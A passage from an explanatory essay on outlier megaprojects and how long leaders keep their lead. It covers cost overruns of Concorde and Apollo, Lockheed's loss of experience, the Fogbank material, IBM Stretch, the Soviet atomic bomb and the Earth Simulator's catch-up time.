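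In March 1974 Benn said that the governments would not recover their development costs and would also lose £200 million on making the 16 production aircraft, or £12.5 million each. Myddelton calculates that the project lost about £9.6 billion in total, in 2007 pounds.

British Airways calculated in 1974 that each seat-mile on Concorde would cost more than three times as much as on a 747. Even with fares 20% above first class, the airline expected to lose up to £25 million a year. In 1979 the government wrote off the £160 million of public capital that British Airways had used to buy the aircraft, and the airline kept flying them until October 2003. There was enough demand to keep a few Concordes in service once the government had absorbed the cost of buying them, but not enough to support a new production line.

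More than twenty years later, no supersonic airliner is in service. The Soviet Tu-144, which first flew two months before Concorde, carried passengers for only about seven months in 1977 and 1978. The American company Boom Supersonic is developing Overture, an airliner that would carry 60 to 80 people at 1.7 times the speed of sound. It would be smaller and slower than Concorde, so the old speed record would stand even if Overture succeeded.

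Boom fired a prototype of the engine's core for the first time in November 2026. It will also use this core in a 42-megawatt turbine for AI data centers, and it plans to sell the turbine before the aircraft engine (InternetUA, *Надзвукові пасажирські польоти можуть повернутися*, 2026). United Airlines head Scott Kirby said in October that Overture would miss its 2029 target (EconoTimes, *United CEO Says Boom Supersonic's Overture Will Miss Its 2029 Target*, 2026).

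NASA is using the X-59, an experimental aircraft designed to soften the sonic boom, to work on the noise problem. It had reached 1.53 times the speed of sound after 41 flights (Comoglio, 2026, *NASA X-59 Reaches Mach 1.53 in First Year of Flight Testing*).

### Apollo and the Saturn V

The Apollo program came much closer to its budget. In 1961 NASA's administrator, James Webb, gave President Kennedy an estimate of about $20 billion for landing people on the Moon. In 1973 NASA told Congress that the program had cost $25.4 billion, about a quarter more than Webb's estimate, without adjusting for a decade of inflation.

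Orloff's *Apollo by the Numbers* (2000), a NASA reference book, lists $19.4 billion in direct appropriations for Apollo. The larger total also covers costs such as facilities and staff.

| Fiscal year | Apollo appropriations, millions of dollars |
|---|---|
| 1962 | 160 |
| 1963 | 617 |
| 1964 | 2,273 |
| 1965 | 2,615 |
| 1966 | 2,967 |
| 1967 | 2,916 |
| 1968 | 2,556 |
| 1969 | 2,025 |
| 1970 | 1,686 |
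| 1971 | 914 |
| 1972 | 601 |
| 1973 | 77 |

Spending peaked in 1966 and had fallen by almost a third by the fiscal year that ended just before the first landing, in July 1969. Some decline was natural once engineers had designed the Saturn V, the program's giant rocket, and built the launch sites. But NASA was also giving up the ability to continue. In August 1968, four months before anyone flew on a Saturn V, it decided not to order more than the original fifteen.

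NASA had planned ten landings, ending with Apollo 20. In January 1970 it canceled Apollo 20 so its rocket could launch the Skylab space station, and in September it canceled two more missions. Astronauts made six landings, the last in December 1972. Thirteen Saturn Vs flew, including the one that launched Skylab, and the remaining two became museum exhibits. The government did not want another mission, even though it would have cost far less than the average landing because the rockets were already built.

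Apollo had no commercial customers. The US government paid for it because it wanted to beat the Soviet Union. In a White House meeting recorded in November 1962, Kennedy told NASA administrator James Webb, "I'm not that interested in space," and said that the spending made sense only as part of the race. The first American landing won that race, so later landings could not serve the same purpose.

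Public support was also weaker than the celebrations of 1969 suggest. Launius, in *Public Opinion Polls and Perceptions of US Human Spaceflight* (2003), found that a majority of Americans thought Apollo was worth its cost only around the time of the first landing, when 53% did. The program's benefits to industry did not create a constituency large enough to keep it going.

Nobody flew a larger rocket than the Saturn V until SpaceX launched Starship in 2023, more than 55 years after the Saturn V's first flight. In April 2026, four astronauts on NASA's Artemis II mission flew around the Moon and back without landing, the first people to go there since 1972. In February 2026, NASA had revised its schedule to put the next American landing in 2028, and China was aiming for 2030.

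### How unusual were the overruns?

The Danish economic geographer Bent Flyvbjerg has spent decades collecting the budgets and results of large projects. In *How Big Things Get Done* (2023), he and Dan Gardner report on more than 16,000 projects from over 20 fields and 136 countries. About 48% finished on or under budget, 8.5% met their targets for both cost and time, and only 0.5% also delivered the promised benefits.

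The average overrun hides large differences in risk. Flyvbjerg and Gardner place a project in the "tail" if its inflation-adjusted cost overrun was at least 50%.

| Type of project | Average overrun | Share of projects in the tail | Average overrun in the tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 120% | 55% | 204% |
| Information technology | 73% | 18% | 447% |
| Aerospace | 60% | 42% | 119% |
| Bridges | 26% | 21% | 107% |
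| Solar power | 1% | 2% | 50% |

Cost overruns are especially lopsided in information technology. If 18% of projects ran over by an average of 447%, those projects alone would add about 80 percentage points to the overall average. The overall average is only 73%, so the other projects must have finished slightly below budget on average. A manager whose last few projects went well may therefore have learned very little about the risk of disaster.

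By these standards, the *Great Eastern* was near the edge of the tail. Concorde's development ran about 260% over budget at constant prices, far worse than even the average aerospace project in the tail. Apollo did better than the aerospace average. None of the three was repeated, so the size of the overrun does not predict well here whether a project will be repeated.

Researchers disagree about which figure to measure an overrun from. Flyvbjerg normally uses the budget at the time of the decision to build. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2018), in a critique of his work on transport projects, prefer the price at the award of the contract, when designs are more complete. This usually gives smaller overruns. For the *Great Eastern*, it gives a larger one, because Russell's bid was lower than Brunel's estimate. The ship's £750,000 cost was 50% above the estimate but 103% above the bid.

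### Could underestimating the cost be useful?

The economist Albert Hirschman thought poor forecasts could do some good. In *Development Projects Observed* (1967), he argued that people underestimate the difficulties of a project but also underestimate their ability to solve them. He called this the "hiding hand" because it hides problems that would otherwise scare people away from worthwhile projects.

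Hirschman's best-known example was a paper mill in what is now Bangladesh. The mill depended on nearby bamboo, which flowered and died soon after production began. Managers then found other supplies and started research into faster-growing plants. He thought they ended up with a more secure source of material than they had planned.

In *The Fallacy of Beneficial Ignorance* (2016), Flyvbjerg tested the idea on 2,062 projects, compared with Hirschman's 11. He reasoned that if the hiding hand usually helps, unexpected benefits should usually exceed unexpected costs. They did in only 22% of the projects. On average, costs were higher than forecast and benefits were lower, so planners had been too optimistic about both.

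This is strong evidence against relying on luck to rescue a project, but it does not show that 78% of the projects were mistakes. Suppose planners expect benefits of 200 from a project costing 100. If the cost rises by 40% and the benefits fall by 10%, the project fails Flyvbjerg's test but still produces benefits of 180 at a cost of 140. Ika (2018), in *Beneficial or Detrimental Ignorance*, accuses Flyvbjerg of testing a straw man of Hirschman's argument.

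Some benefits also take decades to appear. The Sydney Opera House went far over budget, but Dunleavy (1995), in *Policy Disasters*, argues that its value to the city's reputation is much greater than the overrun. An assessment soon after it opened would have left out most of that value.

The *Great Eastern* is the closest of the three cases to Hirschman's idea, since it was not built to lay cable. But the rescue was a good investment mainly because the new owners had paid so little. The £50,000 charter would have recovered only a fifteenth of the price of a £750,000 ship. Concorde fits the idea badly, because ignorance was not the main problem. Avebury writes in *Concorde memories*, a letter to the *Independent*, that Cabinet papers show ministers knew in 1962 that Concorde would not compete with ordinary jets.

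### Overrun or lack of demand?

Lack of demand mattered more than cost in all three cases. The Great Ship Company bought the *Great Eastern* for less than the ship's original budget and still could not fill it. Airlines rejected Concorde even though the British and French governments were paying for the development overrun. The US government never launched two finished Saturn Vs.

The overruns did have indirect effects. The *Great Eastern*'s overrun bankrupted the only company that had planned to use such a ship on the Australian route. Concorde received its safety certificates about six years late, and by then the 747 had changed the market. An earlier Concorde might have sold better, although its running costs and noise would still have limited sales.

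Three famous cases can't show that demand is usually the deciding factor. Overruns probably matter more in an industry such as nuclear power, where builders can be confident that people will buy electricity but not that a new plant can produce it at a competitive price.

Demand can also return. Shipping companies wanted ships as large as the *Great Eastern* once ocean traffic had grown enough to fill them. The United States resumed crewed flights to the Moon when it again had a rival planning to land there. A project may therefore become worth repeating decades later, but by then the original builder may have lost any advantage.

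## What a project leaves behind: skills, suppliers and later products

A builder that waits decades to repeat a project may have to learn the work again. In the earlier example of a ship that cost 200, a second ship would cost 130 because the company already had the designs and tools and had learned from its mistakes. This gives the builder an advantage over a rival starting from nothing, but the advantage shrinks once production stops.

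Much of the saving depends on what workers know how to do. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* uses the sociologists Graham Spinardi and Donald MacKenzie's distinction between explicit and tacit knowledge. Explicit knowledge can be put into words or symbols, so people can store and copy it. Tacit knowledge, such as a welder's feel for a difficult joint, has not been written down and perhaps cannot be. People mostly learn it by working alongside someone who has it, so a company can keep every blueprint and still lose the ability to build the product.

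Suppliers can disappear too, because a firm that makes a part for a single project has little reason to keep the tools and staff after the last order. NASA's contractors employed 376,700 people in 1965, compared with 34,300 at the agency itself, according to *Moonshot*, Kantor and Whalley's 2023 working paper on the economics of the space race. By 1988 contractor employment had fallen to about 29,000. Many of the workers who left presumably took their skills to new employers, but that does little to help a builder who needs the same team again.

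### How fast Lockheed lost experience

One of the best measurements of this decay comes from an ordinary airliner, the Lockheed L-1011 TriStar. Lockheed built 250 TriStars between 1970 and 1984, and Benkard (2000), in *Learning and Forgetting*, analyzed the labor hours for 238 of them. Economists had long known that aircraft take less work to build with practice. In the standard model, each doubling of the total number built cuts the labor per plane by a fixed percentage, often about 20%.

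The first 112 planes fit this model well, with labor per plane falling by 30% each time cumulative output doubled. Plane 112 took 226,000 hours, about a sixth as many as the first. But the hours then rose, reaching a new peak by plane 181, in 1980. The standard model can't explain this rise, because in that model practice only makes a factory more efficient.

Lockheed's output had swung between 4 and 42 planes a year. When the company laid people off, it often could not get the same workers back. Its union contract also let senior workers take junior workers' jobs during layoffs and gave existing staff first claim on vacancies, so a single opening could put as many as ten people into unfamiliar jobs.

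Benkard therefore changed the model so that experience fades. Leaving out some details, the new rule is:

*experience this month = 0.96 × experience last month + planes finished last month*

Benkard estimated from the data that Lockheed kept 96% of its experience from one month to the next. That compounds to 61% over a year, a loss of about 39%. With this loss included, labor per plane falls by about 36% each time experience doubles. Accounting for the loss also explained more than three-quarters of the variation in labor that the standard model had left unexplained.

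This rule also limits how much experience a factory can build up. A factory that finishes two planes a month can never have more than 50 planes' worth, however long it runs, because at that level it loses as much experience each month as it gains.

By the same estimates, if Lockheed had halted production at its most efficient point, the next plane would have taken about 36% more labor after a one-year stop and nearly five times as much after five years. By then the factory would have lost most of the efficiency it had gained since the first plane. Lockheed never stopped for that long, so this calculation goes beyond the data, but a long stop usually follows an outlier project.

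Experience also carried over only partly to new designs. In 1978 Lockheed introduced a shorter L-1011, which it built in the same plants as the older versions. About 70% of the experience carried over, so the first short plane took about 25% more labor than another of the old type would have. Benkard treats 70% as the most that would carry over to an entirely different aircraft.

A simpler explanation, that building two versions side by side was inefficient, fits the data almost as well. Benkard rejects it because the hours began to rise before the new version arrived, and the new version kept getting harder to build for about two years while the mix of models stayed the same.

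The 39% figure does not apply to every industry. Earlier researchers estimated even faster losses in wartime shipyards and service franchises, but these businesses, like aircraft manufacturing, depended on manual work and had high staff turnover. Chemical plants and chip factories learn mostly by adjusting the production process, and a company might expect to keep a record of those adjustments.

### The warhead material that had to be reinvented

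The American nuclear weapons program lost the process for making a secret material code-named Fogbank, which is used in the W76, a warhead for submarine-launched missiles. The Y-12 plant in Tennessee made Fogbank in the 1980s, but later stopped production and dismantled its Fogbank facilities except for a small pilot plant. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains American warheads, set out to make Fogbank again so it could refurbish the W76.

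The NNSA ran into trouble making Fogbank because it had few records of the process and almost everyone who knew it well had retired or left, according to *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress. The NNSA had recognized the danger from the start and planned to open a new plant early, practice in the pilot plant and develop a substitute material in case Fogbank failed.

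The agency did not follow the plan. The new plant opened about a year late, and the agency cut back work in the pilot plant to pay for other programs. It also shelved the substitute, partly because it was confident it could make Fogbank again. Yet in its own review of an earlier warhead program, the agency had warned against relying on past success in this way.

In March 2007 the agency discovered problems with its final batches of Fogbank. An emergency effort to fix them failed, and the first refurbished warhead was finished in September 2008, a year late. GAO put the extra cost at $69 million, made up of $22 million to solve the production problems, $23 million for the substitute and $24 million to keep the warhead assembly plant on standby. This was only about 2% of the program's estimated cost at the time, but it excluded the cost of building the new Fogbank plant.

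The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes* cites a 2009 article in a Los Alamos laboratory journal on one of the technical difficulties. Staff had reconstructed the process from historical records, but their Fogbank was purer than the original. The warhead needed the impurity, so they had to change the process to put it back. If the original workers had never realized that the impurity mattered, even perfect records of what they knew would not have been enough to reproduce the material.

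The NNSA denied that it had forgotten how to make Fogbank. In the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), the agency said that any new production line for such a complex material would have had difficulties, and that losing experienced staff had made them worse. The Center blamed bad management rather than a lack of expertise.

GAO's timeline partly supports the center, because the plant opened late by almost exactly as long as the warhead was delayed. But the original schedule already allowed two years for test runs, which a team that still knew the process would probably not have needed. Management made the delay caused by lost knowledge longer than necessary.

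The loss was also temporary. Eight years after deciding to restart production, the agency had Fogbank that it considered at least as good as the original. But GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2020) lists restarting other old production lines among the risks to a later warhead, the W80-4. Replacing old plants has also been slow. A new uranium facility at Y-12 is six years behind schedule, so an existing one may have to keep running until 2035, according to Breaking Defense's *Costs and delays on NNSA construction projects more than doubled since 2023* (2026).

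### Could the world forget how to build the bomb?

In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* (1995), MacKenzie and Spinardi argue that the practical skills needed to build nuclear weapons could disappear, so a country could lose much more than one material. They were responding to the common claim that nuclear weapons cannot be uninvented.

They argue that if weapons designers need judgment that they can acquire only from experienced colleagues and real tests, a long enough halt in design and testing would leave nobody to teach the next generation. The physics would still be in textbooks, but a country might no longer be able to build a weapon, or at least be confident that its weapons would work.

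Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, applies the idea to everything a country needs to make nuclear weapons, including materials and institutions as well as skills. Ritchie argues that dismantling this whole system would make disarmament hard to reverse.

However, losing every experienced designer would not necessarily put a bomb out of reach. In the Nth Country Experiment, described in Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb*, the American weapons laboratory at Livermore asked three young physicists who knew little about nuclear weapons to design one using only unclassified information, and they produced a design.

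But they did not have to manufacture anything, and the NNSA's trouble with Fogbank was in manufacturing. The evidence therefore supports only a limited version of MacKenzie and Spinardi's claim. A country that stops making nuclear weapons may need years to start again, but it would not have to repeat the original discovery.

This makes it harder for a builder to keep a lead. Tacit knowledge is the hardest part of a project for rivals to copy, but the builder can lose it by stopping work. Explicit knowledge lasts much longer, but rivals can use it once it leaks or is published.

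### IBM's Stretch

A company can preserve some of what it learned from a project by using that knowledge in a later product. In the mid-1950s IBM was falling behind in scientific computing, and the engineer Stephen Dunwell proposed a machine that would advance every part of computer design at once. The Los Alamos weapons laboratory ordered this machine, officially the IBM 7030 but commonly called Stretch.

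IBM promised that Stretch would be 100 times as fast as the 704, its best scientific machine. By IBM's own account, it was only 30 to 40 times as fast. IBM cut the price from $13.5 million to $7.8 million and so lost money on every machine it sold. Only nine went into service before the company withdrew Stretch, and Dunwell became the scapegoat. Even so, Stretch was the fastest computer in the world until 1964, when a machine from Control Data Corporation beat it.

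Stretch was not an isolated spike, because IBM used many of its advances in System/360, the family of computers it announced in 1964. The advances included new circuits, better ways of connecting other equipment, and memory protection, which stops one program from interfering with another's data. Thirty years after Stretch, products based on the System/360 architecture brought in more than half of IBM's revenue.

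IBM was looking for other uses of Stretch's technology before it delivered the first machine in 1961. An internal report, IBM (1958), describes a committee that Dunwell and a colleague set up in November 1958 to study a cheaper computer for a broader market. Some staff also worked on both Stretch and later IBM computers. Gene Amdahl, one of the main contributors to the early plans for Stretch, resigned when he learned that Dunwell would lead the project, but he returned in 1960 to work on System/360.

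IBM has an interest in presenting an expensive failure as the start of a success. Nobody knows how well System/360 would have done without Stretch. IBM itself calls System/360 a $5 billion gamble, which is about 370 times the original price of one Stretch. Stretch gave IBM useful technology, but the company needed a much larger investment to turn that technology into a dominant position.

IBM could reuse a circuit or a method of protecting memory from Stretch in a quite different machine, whereas Lockheed's workers had to become quick at assembling a particular aircraft, the L-1011. IBM also made the transfer within a few years, while people who had worked on Stretch were still available.

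### Measuring the benefits to everyone else

Governments often cite spillovers to defend ambitious projects. Two major studies of American programs differ widely on how large these spillovers can be.

Gross and Sampat (2023), in *America, Jump-Started*, studied the Office of Scientific Research and Development, which funded American military research, including work on radar, during the Second World War. They used data on every invention the office funded to examine how the money affected innovation in different parts of the country. The funding helped create technology clusters, with more high-tech businesses and jobs, and the effects lasted until at least the 1970s.

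The growth was still under way about 25 years after the wartime funding ended, so the contracts themselves can't have sustained it. Gross and Sampat think the clusters reinforced themselves, because inventors and firms benefited from being close to one another. The American Economic Association gives the example of Route 128 near Boston, the country's leading technology district before Silicon Valley.

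Kantor and Whalley looked for similar effects from the space race. NASA chose firms that were already strong, so comparing places with and without NASA contracts would be misleading. The researchers instead used declassified CIA reports on Soviet space technology to work out which technologies a space program needed. They then searched American patents from before 1958 to find which industries in which counties already had relevant skills.

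Finally, they compared the growth of these industries with that of others from 1947 to 1992. They defined the relevant skills using Soviet rather than American technology, which made the results less likely to simply reflect NASA's choice of contractors.

Kantor and Whalley (2025), in *Moonshot*, the published version of their study, found only modest economic effects. Space industries in the favored counties grew by 35% to 50% in measures such as employment and capital, Kantor said in an American Economic Association interview (*Technological spillovers*, 2025). But the researchers found no sign that other industries in the same counties, or neighboring counties, benefited. The space firms produced more because they had more workers and equipment, and there was little evidence that they became more productive.

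Each dollar of space spending added about 30 cents to local output. General government spending usually adds 60 to 80 cents, according to Florida State University (2026), where Kantor works. By this measure, the space program stimulated local economies at most half as much as general government spending.

This estimate changed greatly during the research, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on the exact figure. Kantor and Whalley's 2023 working paper put the gain at $1.60 per dollar and compared it with estimates of $1.80 to $2 for other public spending. In both versions, the space program did no better than ordinary spending, and that result matters more for anyone hoping that a similar project will pay for itself through spillovers.

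The study may still have missed some benefits. It covers only manufacturing in large urban counties, so it leaves out services such as satellite communications. It also excludes work at universities and NASA's own research centers, as well as any benefits abroad.

Kantor attributes the small effect to the space race mostly combining and speeding up existing ideas instead of producing new basic knowledge. This does not fully explain the difference between the two studies, since Gross and Sampat describe the wartime program as applied research too. However, the wartime office funded a wide range of work, while the Moon program had a much narrower goal. The studies also measured different outcomes, and a region can gain inventors and new companies without a measurable rise in the productivity of its existing factories.

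### Which benefits support a lead

A benefit supports a lead only if rivals do not also get it. One thing IBM learned from Stretch, how to have a computer work on many things at once, became a basic principle of supercomputer design and so helped IBM's competitors too. The revenue from System/360, by contrast, went to IBM and could pay for its next products.

A builder can still benefit from a project with small spillovers if it keeps the gains to itself, but this does not describe the space race well. If the contractors did not become more productive, they gained little that would help them outperform other firms once the contracts ended. NASA had even less to keep, because about nine-tenths of the people on its projects worked for other organizations.

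A spillover that weakens a company's lead can strengthen its country's lead. When an engineer who had learned radar on one firm's wartime contract joined a competitor on Route 128, the first firm lost some of its advantage, but the skill stayed in the United States. The government could therefore benefit even if the original contractor failed, as long as the engineers stayed in the country and kept finding work that used what they knew.

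## How quickly rivals matched past leaders

Skills and designs can also leave the country that paid for them, as the secrets of the Manhattan Project did. How long a rival takes to reach the leader's level depends on when it starts in earnest as well as on how fast it works:

*lag = delay before the rival starts + time the rival then needs*

The delay between the leader finishing and a rival starting is negative if the rival was already at work when the leader finished. Proof that something can be done mainly shortens this delay. Published science, spying and hired experts shorten the work that follows, but the rival still needs its own materials and factories.

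### The Soviet bomb

The Manhattan Project cost around $23 billion in 2018 dollars, according to Grace. The historian Michael Gordin writes in *How Long Until Armageddon?* that the project took three and a half years and produced the first nuclear explosion on July 16, 1945. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb 49 months later, on August 29, 1949.

The Soviet government had known for years that a bomb was probably feasible. According to the historian David Holloway in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway’s Interview* (2018), a Soviet agent in London passed on the MAUD report in October 1941. This British study concluded that 25 pounds of enriched uranium would be enough for a bomb. Nobody in Moscow acted on it. The German army was approaching the city, and Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected a trap.

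Stalin approved a small atomic research project in September 1942. As late as May 1945, its scientific head, Igor Kurchatov, was asking for only about 400 more people for his laboratory. On August 20, two weeks after the United States destroyed Hiroshima, Stalin made the bomb the state's highest priority. The bombing had influenced him much more than a secret report that such a weapon was possible.

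The basic physics was public. In 1940 Rudolf Peierls, a refugee physicist in Britain, published a paper on how to calculate a critical mass, though he had wondered whether to. In 1941 two Soviet physicists, Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton, used the paper to work out that a bomb would need about 10 kilograms of material. The British work that led to the MAUD report also built on it.

Spies gave Soviet scientists information they could not yet find out for themselves. The physicist Klaus Fuchs, who worked at Los Alamos, reported that plutonium atoms split spontaneously, which complicates the design of a bomb. Soviet researchers could not have discovered this themselves because they had no plutonium to test. Fuchs also described the Nagasaki bomb in detail, and Khariton told Holloway that he and Kurchatov copied its design because they were under pressure to finish quickly.

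Fuchs was one of several sources. For a couple of years Moscow learned about the Manhattan Project chiefly through Britain, according to another Atomic Heritage Foundation interview. The historians Harvey Klehr and John Earl Haynes have since identified a fourth spy inside the project, Oscar Seborer. They are waiting for the US government to declassify files on his work, according to The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project* (2019).

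Secrecy made the stolen material less useful. Kurchatov could not tell most of his scientists where his information came from, so they had to repeat the work themselves. Some thought another Soviet group was studying the same problems, and many admired his scientific intuition.

After Germany's defeat, the Soviet Union brought in about 200 German specialists. One of them, Nikolaus Riehl, became a key figure at a plant that made uranium metal for reactors, and he received the Soviet Union's highest honor after the 1949 atomic test. Soviet physicists searching Germany also found 100 tons of hidden uranium oxide. Kurchatov thought this find saved a year on the first Soviet experimental reactor, which started up in December 1946.

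Getting enough uranium was the hardest part of the Soviet bomb program. By Gordin's account, General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, had secured 97% of the world's known supply. In August 1945 the Soviet government did not know where it would get enough. But uranium seemed rare mostly because few people had looked for it. In 1946 Soviet prospectors found large deposits in Soviet-occupied Germany. By 1951 the Soviet program involved more than 600,000 people, about half in prospecting or mining.

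Kurchatov had planned to have a bomb in 1947. Engineers had to close the first plutonium production reactor for a year, and the enrichment plants produced no highly enriched uranium until 1951. Copying the bomb took the Soviet Union four years from Stalin's order to the test, about six months longer than the United States had taken to invent it. Gordin adds that no country has built one faster than the Manhattan Project did. Most later builders had smaller economies and less reason to hurry, but even knowing that a bomb could be built has never made up for that.

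### American forecasts and what the spies saved

Americans spent the four years of their monopoly guessing when it would end. Gordin collects their forecasts.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Expected Soviet bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Groves | September 1945 | up to ten years away, at a peacetime pace |
| Leo Szilard, physicist | October 1945 | perhaps 1951 |
| Groves | November 1945 | 1960 to 1965, if the Soviets worked in complete secrecy |
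| Senator Arthur Vandenberg | December 1945 | perhaps 1947 |
| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 1946 | about 1951 |
| Arthur Compton, physicist | 1948 | 1952 at the earliest, possibly after 1970 |
| CIA | September 1948 | probably mid-1953, mid-1950 at the earliest |

The first Soviet atomic test came ten months before the earliest date the CIA had given. Forecasters with more secret information tended to predict later dates. Groves knew how hard the industrial work was and how little uranium was left for anyone else, and Gordin thinks he was right about which obstacles would slow the Soviets most. But Groves did not allow for Stalin's willingness to sacrifice the civilian economy. Forecasters were also vague about whether they were predicting a working reactor, a test or a stockpile. In 1945 a popular forecast was that a Soviet bomb was five years away, and that forecast was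 still popular in 1948.

Historians have only rough estimates of how much time spying saved the Soviet bomb project. Holloway has put it at "months or even years", according to the Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995). MiGFlug's *The Spy Who Gave Stalin the Bomb*, an article on a company blog, gives one to two years and credits unnamed historians. If that range is right, the Soviet Union would have tested its first bomb between August 1950 and August 1951 without spies. Szilard, Bethe and Seitz had expected a Soviet bomb in about 1951, and their forecasts did not explicitly allow for espionage, so they may have judged Soviet abilities quite well.

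The stolen design may have saved the Soviets less than one to two years, though. A stolen design saves time only if design work is delaying the program, and for much of this period the Soviets were short of uranium and plutonium. Holloway thinks they would have built a bomb without the intelligence, but more slowly.

### Six Cold War races

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom compares the bomb with five other contests between the superpowers. He concludes that rivals typically lag by a few months to a few years in strategically important technologies. His table gives only years, so the months below come from the dates of the tests and flights.

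| Technology | First | Nearest rival | Bostrom's gap, in months | Gap on another definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States, July 1945 | Soviet Union, August 1949 | 49 | same |
| Fusion bomb | United States, November 1952 | Soviet Union, November 1955 | 36 | 9, counting a Soviet test in August 1953 |
| Satellite | Soviet Union, October 1957 | United States, January 1958 | 4 | same |
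| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, April 1961 | United States, May 1961 | 1 | 10, counting only flights into orbit |
| Intercontinental missile | United States, 1959 | Soviet Union, 1960 | 4 | 15, with the Soviet Union ahead, counting long-range tests |
| Missile with several independently aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 60 | same |

Bostrom's dates are correct, with one inconsistency. He lists the Soviet fusion bomb under 1953 in his table, but his 36-month gap fits only the test of November 1955. He explains in his notes that the 1953 bomb involved some fusion, while the 1955 bomb was the first to get most of its power from fusion.

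Which country led in missiles depends on the definition. Bostrom counts deployed weapons, which puts the United States slightly ahead. Counting successful test flights puts the Soviet Union ahead, because its R-7 flew successfully in August 1957 and the American Atlas did not cover its full range until November 1958. Bostrom acknowledges that such gaps are "often somewhat arbitrary". His range from one month to five years, and the alternative definitions give gaps of four months to five years.

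The United States had announced its plans for a satellite in 1955 and begun work on human spaceflight in 1958, so it was close to finishing both when the Soviet Union got there first. The very short gaps, such as the four months for the satellite, are therefore not the time it took to copy the leader. To estimate how long its record will stand, a leader needs to know what its rivals have already started.

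These figures describe two superpowers that were watching each other and willing to pay almost anything. Other countries took much longer. Britain tested a fission bomb in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964. Some never built the technology themselves. Bostrom lists Britain as having long-range missiles from 1968, but it bought them from the United States. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, in a guest contribution to Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), argues that a new technology usually spreads by being sold, because its inventors earn more when more people use it. War is the main exception, since a buyer may be an enemy.

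Bostrom thinks mathematical inventions may be a better guide to AI than bombs and rockets, because such inventions need no new physical infrastructure. British government cryptographers discovered the main ideas of public-key cryptography, which lets strangers exchange secret messages, in the early 1970s and kept them secret. Academics found the same ideas independently and published them in 1976 and 1978, ending a British lead of several years.

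### The Earth Simulator

The closest parallel in computing is the Earth Simulator, a Japanese supercomputer for modeling the climate. The government decided to fund it in 1997, largely because of the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases, a Japanese participant named Sato told GridToday (2002). The electronics company NEC built it, and the project cost 60 billion yen, roughly $500 million at the time.

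The TOP500 list ranks the world's fastest computers twice a year by their speed at solving a large set of equations. The Earth Simulator entered the list in June 2002 at 35.86 teraflops (trillion calculations per second), almost five times the speed of the previous leader, IBM's ASCI White at the Livermore weapons laboratory. TOP500's *No. 1 system from June 2002 to June 2004* calls the leap unparalleled in the list's history. The machine had as much computing power as the next twelve combined, according to eWeek's *NEC Builds Worlds Fastest System*.

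The Earth Simulator stayed first on the TOP500 list for 29 months and five editions, until November 2004. Its score stayed the same throughout, while its rivals' scores rose. It was 4.6 times as fast as the second-place machine in November 2002, but only 2.6 times as fast in November 2003. Third place in the 2003 list went to a cluster Virginia Tech had built from 1,100 Apple computers.

Because the Earth Simulator's performance did not change, the 29 months are a rare direct measurement of catch-up time. By contrast, when the Soviet Union reached the American position of 1945 in August 1949, the United States had spent those four years building more and better atomic bombs.

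Some Americans called the shock of NEC's Earth Simulator "Computenik", after Sputnik, the first Soviet satellite. The Department of Energy, the National Science Foundation and the defense research agency DARPA all started programs in response, according to Fun in Space's course page *Week 12 — The Earth Simulator*. Critics complained that the United States had come to rely on clusters of ordinary chips because they were cheap. NEC had instead used vector processors, which apply one instruction to a whole row of numbers at once and suit many scientific problems.

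Blue Gene/L, the machine that took first place, owed little to this response. IBM and Livermore had announced their partnership on it in November 2001, seven months before the Earth Simulator topped the list. It used tens of thousands of small, low-power processors rather than copying the Japanese design. It reached 70.7 teraflops in November 2004, when it was only partly built. IBM expected it to reach 360 teraflops the next year, ten times the Earth Simulator's speed, according to Network Computing's *U.S. Wins In Supercomputer Wars*, but it reached 281.

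American institutions were also already strong. Even in June 2002, the Department of Energy held six of the top seven places, according to Route Fifty's *U.S. gains in supercomputing but loses top spot* (2002). Japan had one exceptional machine and did not lead the list again until 2011.

The Earth Simulator may have led for longer than 29 months at the work it was built to do. It ran the TOP500 test at 87% of its theoretical maximum speed, and Route Fifty reported that the big American machines achieved a smaller share of theirs on real problems. James Decker of the Department of Energy told GridToday that the department's nuclear weapons computers were not very efficient at many of the scientific problems his office wanted to solve. A rival can therefore beat a machine's speed record without matching it at the work its owner needed it to do.

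### Unable, or not trying

A long lag may mean that rivals could not match the leader or that they saw no reason to. One rough way to distinguish these is to measure how long a rival waited before starting separately from how long it then needed to catch up.

| Follower | Delay before starting | Time then needed | Total lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM's Blue Gene/L | started 7 months early | 36 months | 29 months |
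| Soviet atomic bomb | 1 month | 48 months | 49 months |
| British atomic bomb | 18 months | 69 months | 87 months |
| Chinese human spaceflight | 31 years | 11 years | 42 years |

The starting points are the announcement of Blue Gene/L, Stalin's order of August 1945, Britain's decision in January 1947 to build its own bomb, and China's approval of its current crewed space program in 1992. They are somewhat arbitrary, since the Soviet Union already had a small project and China had considered crewed flight earlier. The most surprising case is Britain, which needed almost six years even though its scientists had worked at Los Alamos, giving it better access to experts than any spy network could provide. It had to build its own reactors and plutonium plant.

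Rivals who badly wanted a product but could not make it are easier to find in earlier centuries. China kept its monopoly on silk for more than two thousand years, partly by executing anyone who revealed the method. Romans paid high prices for the cloth but never learned to make it. Chinese potters were making porcelain by about AD 600, and Europeans mastered it only in the eighteenth century. Bostrom infers that the lag between leaders and rivals has shrunk as knowledge has travelled faster.

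The wheel took even longer to reach practical use in the Americas. People there could make wheels, and put them on toys before Columbus, but they probably had no use for carts because they lacked suitable animals to pull them.

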